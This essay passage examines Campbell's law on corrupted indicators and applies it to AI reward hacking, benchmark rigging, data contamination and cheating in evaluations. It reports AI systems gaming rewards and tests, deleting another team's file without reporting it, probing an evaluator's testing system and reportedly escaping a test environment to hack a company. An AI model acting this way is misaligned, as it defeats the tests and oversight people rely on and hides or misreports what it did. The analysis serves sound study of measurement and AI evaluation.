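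The model also omits any reward for a high score, though most of Campbell's cases involve one. Manheim and Garrabrant treat rewards separately, as "cobra effects", in which the regulator gives the agent a new goal equal to the old one plus M_R. The Texarkana contractors, whose pay depended on pupils' gains, fit this description better than the one labelled with Campbell's name. The name "cobra effect" comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people began breeding them and India ended up with more cobras than before. That increase is a distortion of the second kind, but the formal version leaves it out because the agent again changes only something that raises the metric.

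### Why the difference matters for remedies

A regulator who faces only the regressional effect can correct for it. In the example, half of a course's score is error on average, so the department could halve every score and get an unbiased estimate of learning. Once the contractor submits only courses with M_A above 1, halving the scores gives an average estimate of about 1.37 for approved courses, while their true average is about 1.0. To correct for this, the department needs to know how the contractor is choosing courses, which he has no reason to disclose.

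Manheim therefore treats the design of a metric as two problems: matching the metric to the goal, and preventing people from exploiting the difference between them. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes the main strategies in detail. All four strategies in the table can hinder gaming, but they differ in their effect on ordinary measurement error.

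| Strategy | How it hinders gaming | Effect on measurement error |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People cannot aim at a metric they do not know | None |
| Randomisation | People do not know which measures will count most | None, and random weights may fit the goal less well |
| Diversification | Raising one measure may not raise the others | Smaller, if the errors are independent |
| Choosing the metric afterwards | People may game a measure that ends up not counting | Smaller, if the evaluators drop inaccurate measures |

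Diversification is the most useful of these against measurement error. If the department averaged two evaluations with independent errors, a third of a passing score would be error instead of half. Diversification helps less against gaming when one trick works on every measure. Manheim points out that testing more subjects doesn't stop pupils from cheating on tests. It may still reduce the distortion of teaching, since a school judged only on reading and arithmetic gets no credit for science or art.

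Keeping a metric secret becomes less effective over time, because people see who gets rewarded and work out why. Manheim thinks secrecy works best for a metric that evaluators use once and then replace, like a new exam paper each year, but he concedes that knowing the usual types of question still gives an unfair advantage. Koretz and colleagues studied score inflation of roughly this kind. Secrecy would have helped the Bank of England even less in 1972, because banks were not trying to influence the money figures. The Bank needed to understand how its reform would change their behaviour, which is the other half of Manheim's advice on metrics that distort a system. After the failures of 1980, the government turned to diversification, monitoring several definitions of money at once.

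Using random weights or choosing the metric afterwards makes evaluation less fair, since people cannot tell in advance what will earn a reward. Choosing the metric afterwards also gives evaluators discretion that they may use corruptly, which would move the corruption from the people being judged to their judges.

Manheim also suggests weakening the incentive, for instance by paying a bonus for reaching a set standard instead of rewarding every extra point. But Chicago's school probation rule set such a standard, and cheating rose in the classrooms at risk of missing it. Another option is to use a metric only for diagnosis, with no reward attached, which would remove much of the pressure to corrupt it as long as no one later attached one. England's phonics check for young children began as a test to identify pupils who might struggle to read, but according to Manheim, it quickly became a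 way to grade their teachers and schools.

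## Campbell's law in arguments about AI rewards and benchmarks

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system does something, a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. As Hadshar recounts in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the boat went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

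Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the reward an AI system is trained on and what its designers want. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, the designers wanted the system to race well but rewarded it for hitting targets. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving the intended goal, such as driving in circles to hit targets instead of racing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, count a reward as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the designers' true preferences. Almost every reward is misspecified by that standard, so knowing that a reward is misspecified is little help in predicting how much harm will follow.

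### How AI writers cite Campbell

*Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) names only Goodhart's law, but some of its cases fit Campbell's better. In one case, England set targets in the 2000s for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free up staff, or kept patients queuing in ambulances. The targets had distorted the activity they measured, as Campbell's second law describes. The figures also became unreliable, as his first law predicts. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90 percent of patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time.

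Writers who cite Campbell often treat his paper as another source for Goodhart's law. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) does this when discussing leaderboards, which rank AI systems by score. Once people build systems mainly to score well, the new systems may differ from those on which researchers first validated the score, so the score may no longer measure quality. This argument involves only Goodhart's law. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) also cites Campbell under Goodhart's name, but it comes closer to Campbell's law, arguing that metrics shape the world they measure and that whole research programmes can form around a metric. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) distinguishes the two laws and describes Campbell's as a related effect in social systems under pressure.

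Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, treats the two laws as one. He states only the first, but his examples illustrate the second: teaching to the test, and researchers who are judged on their number of publications and split their results into many thin papers.

These writers also draw different conclusions. Heylighen uses the law to argue that nobody can write down an adequate measure of human values, but rejects the idea that AI systems will try to dominate humanity. Hadshar cites Campbell's paper, among other examples from education, as evidence that behaviour like reward hacking is widespread in human institutions. She also finds strong evidence of reward hacking in AI systems, but no catastrophic cases as of 2023.

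### The argument step by step

The argument that these citations support has four steps:

1. Designers cannot measure what they want, so they train on a proxy.
2. Training pushes the proxy up.
3. As the proxy rises, it separates from the goal.
4. More capable systems separate the two further.

AI developers can hardly avoid using proxies as rewards. Developers of chatbots often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences and use its predictions as the reward. A long or flattering answer can then score well without being true. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check, but a lucky guess may pass as easily as sound reasoning. Even a win at chess can be a poor proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which models told to beat a strong chess program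 often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

Training generally raises the proxy, but Maier and colleagues point out that it never produces a system that maximises the reward perfectly. Data and computing power are limited, and a system can learn the wrong lesson from its examples. For example, a system trained to recognise insects in nature photographs may learn to look for foliage. This imperfection gives the system a second way to depart from what its designers wanted, so it doesn't weaken the argument.

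### When raising a proxy does harm

The claim that proxy and goal separate could mean that the proxy becomes a worse guide to the goal, or that the goal itself suffers. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the first can happen without the second. Like Manheim and Garrabrant, they start from a proxy M that equals the goal G plus an error X. They represent optimisation as keeping only the cases in which M is above a threshold m, and then raising m. This simplification suits AI training fairly well, since training is a search among possible systems for those with a high reward.

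Suppose that G and X are normally distributed around 0, with variances a and b and covariance c. At high thresholds, the average of G among the remaining cases is about

m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

If the goal has twice the variance of the error and the two are unrelated, the fraction is two thirds, so raising the threshold by three points raises the goal by two. As the threshold rises, the correlation between M and G among the remaining cases falls towards zero. Someone who looked only at the correlation would conclude that the proxy had failed, even though raising it still increased the goal.

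Their harmful example has a heavy-tailed error, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. The largest errors also tend to occur where the goal is low. The goal averages 1 before selection. In one version, its average among the cases that remain after selection at a threshold m is about 1/m², which is 0.01 when m is 10 and 0.0025 when m is 20.

| Kind of error | What happens to the goal as the proxy rises |
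|---|---|
| Normal, with less variance than a normal goal | It keeps rising ("benign") |
| Heavy-tailed and unrelated to a light-tailed goal | It stays short of its maximum ("weak") |
| Heavy-tailed and largest where the goal is low | It falls to its minimum ("strong") |

The effect on the goal therefore depends on both how often extreme errors occur and how they relate to the goal. In the harmful example, the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. Harm is possible even with normal distributions if the error varies more than the goal and rises as the goal falls. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction above is −0.25, so raising the proxy lowers the goal.

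Maier and colleagues think harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down the goal, so they can't calculate the distribution of the error or find the point where more training becomes harmful. But not knowing the distribution isn't evidence that it is a bad one. Their better argument is that human preferences involve many things a reward leaves out, and the error can grow along any of them. Developers might still notice the damage once it began if people examined the system's behaviour during training. That would work best if the damage came gradually.

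### Whether more capable systems do worse

An early test of this found that the damage was sometimes sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained systems in four simulations on nine deliberately flawed rewards. In a traffic simulation, the goal included short commutes, but the reward used the cars' average speed. Smaller networks let a car they controlled merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

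Five of the nine rewards led to worse results on the true goal, and in four of these the behaviour changed abruptly as the networks grew. In most cases the reward correlated strongly with the true goal, so a strong correlation did not guarantee good results. The other four did no harm. In a video game, for example, larger networks rewarded for surviving without shooting flew better and scored more points. Because the researchers chose the nine rewards, five in nine isn't an estimate of how often a flawed reward does harm.

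Recent models show a different pattern. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The rates below come from Gray Swan and a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

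| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models are near the top of this table, so greater capability doesn't always lead to more reward hacking. That doesn't refute Pan and colleagues, who kept the reward fixed and changed the size of the network. Gray Swan compared finished products from companies that use different rewards and may have trained their models specifically not to cheat. Its results show that developers can keep cheating rare in capable models, at least in these scenarios.

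The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from tests in which models had to hack into simulated computer systems. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not try more often. AISI attributed much of the variation to how developers had trained the models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 to 14.1 percent for five models, with 475 runs each.

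The danger can still grow while the rate stays the same, because a more capable model can do more damage when it cheats. After AISI accidentally gave one model an impossible exercise, the model tried and failed to break into AISI's testing system by running code on an outside service. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security test. The fourth step is therefore more convincing as a claim about how bad reward hacking can get than about how often it happens.

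### Corruption without a motive

The main objection to applying Campbell's law to AI is that Campbell was describing people with something at stake. The Texarkana contractors earned money for higher scores, and Chicago teachers cheated more when low scores threatened their schools. A system in training may have no interest in its reward and may not represent it at all. Heylighen argues that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users. He still accepts that reward hacking is real, so on his view it must have a cause other than ambition or greed.

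Selection can corrupt an indicator even when nothing intends to game it. Suppose a chatbot gives many answers to each question, and the people rating them slightly prefer the confident ones. Training strengthens whatever led to the higher ratings, so after many rounds the chatbot sounds confident whether or not it is right. This can happen without the chatbot wanting approval. In an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), researchers discuss whether Campbell's law is universal, comparing cases that range from peacock feathers, which require no intent, to test scores. They conclude that using a proxy creates a "pressure" that pushes it away from its goal.

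Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that the absence of people makes the problem worse. They say that people often ignore obvious ways to raise a number, whereas an AI model will not, and that a model adapts directly to its evaluation. This is true of a reward during training, but a test of a finished model doesn't normally change the model unless somebody at the company uses the result.

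The reply from selection relies more on Goodhart's law than on Campbell's, because a reward, like the Bank of England's equation, can fail without anyone exploiting it. Anyone who cites Campbell for this reply accepts his conclusion without his explanation. Findings about which teachers cheated, and how exam security might have stopped them, are then of little use for understanding a system with no motives, but the method of checking a score against a second test still applies.

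Campbell had a theory of selection without intent, but it was part of his work on evolution. Heylighen describes Campbell's idea of "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For instance, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Taste is a proxy for safety that nobody designed, and it can mislead an animal that meets an unfamiliar food. This theory would be a better source for the reply than Campbell's law on social indicators.

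The objection is weaker for some current models. AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. By "cheating", AISI doesn't necessarily mean that a model intended to deceive. But if an agent does aim for a high score, it is more like the people Campbell described than a system shaped only by selection is.

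### Benchmarks and the companies behind them

A benchmark is a set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Benchmarks don't raise this problem, because the companies that build the systems clearly have an interest in the scores. Song, An and colleagues point out in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) that benchmark scores now influence purchases, investments and government decisions. Campbell's law applies literally here, since people can gain by raising a number that others base decisions on.

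One well-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) as a detailed account of systematic gaming of the site's ratings. Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, luck alone would make the highest score about two standard errors too high on average.

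Campbell compared indicators to votes, and Gordienko and colleagues apply the comparison to benchmarks, treating each dataset as a voter, each model as a candidate and training on a dataset's questions as a bribe. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, the median model would have to train on the questions for 16 subjects to come first by average score. It would need about 45 if the leaderboard instead ranked models by how often they beat each other. These figures show how hard rigging would be under each rule, but not how often companies do it.

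Test questions can also get into training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for it by comparing models' results on original and reworded questions, since a model that has memorised a question should do better on the original. They first checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. That training raised accuracy on the original questions, relative to the reworded ones, by nearly 19 percentage points.

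However, Xiao and Cheng found that the ranking of 47 public models barely changed when they used the reworded questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination inflates scores fairly evenly. But their evidence that leaked questions inflate scores comes mainly from the deliberately contaminated models, and the public models, which were older ones such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, may have had little contamination. If contamination does raise all scores by about the same amount, a buyer can still use them to choose between models, but they would mislead a government that wants to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill.

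Cheating during the test may inflate scores much less evenly. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Their cheating included finding published solutions online, and it inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Models that cheat more gain more, which could change how they rank. Strict instructions reduced the cheating but did not end it.

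### Effects on AI development

Most of this evidence concerns Campbell's first law, the corruption of the score. Under the second law, benchmarks would also distort what companies build. Song and colleagues suggest that competition may encourage developers to optimise for exam success, but their experiment tests how far scores depend on leaked information, not how developers spend their time. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* makes a stronger claim, that research programmes form around metrics, but a programme built around a good metric could be worthwhile.

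The most direct evidence is training on the test task, which Gordienko and colleagues describe as using knowledge of the evaluation tasks in training without including the test questions. Developers who do this have changed their work because of the benchmark, much as teachers do when they drill familiar kinds of question. Rewording the questions may not reveal the practice, because the new versions test the same skill in much the same format. The practice is not always harmful, since a model trained on many mathematics problems may become better at mathematics.

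To show a distortion, researchers would have to find out what developers neglected in order to raise their scores. They could compare progress on skills with prominent benchmarks to progress on similar skills without them, as studies of schools have looked at untested subjects. They would need tests that developers could not train for. Gray Swan already keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data.
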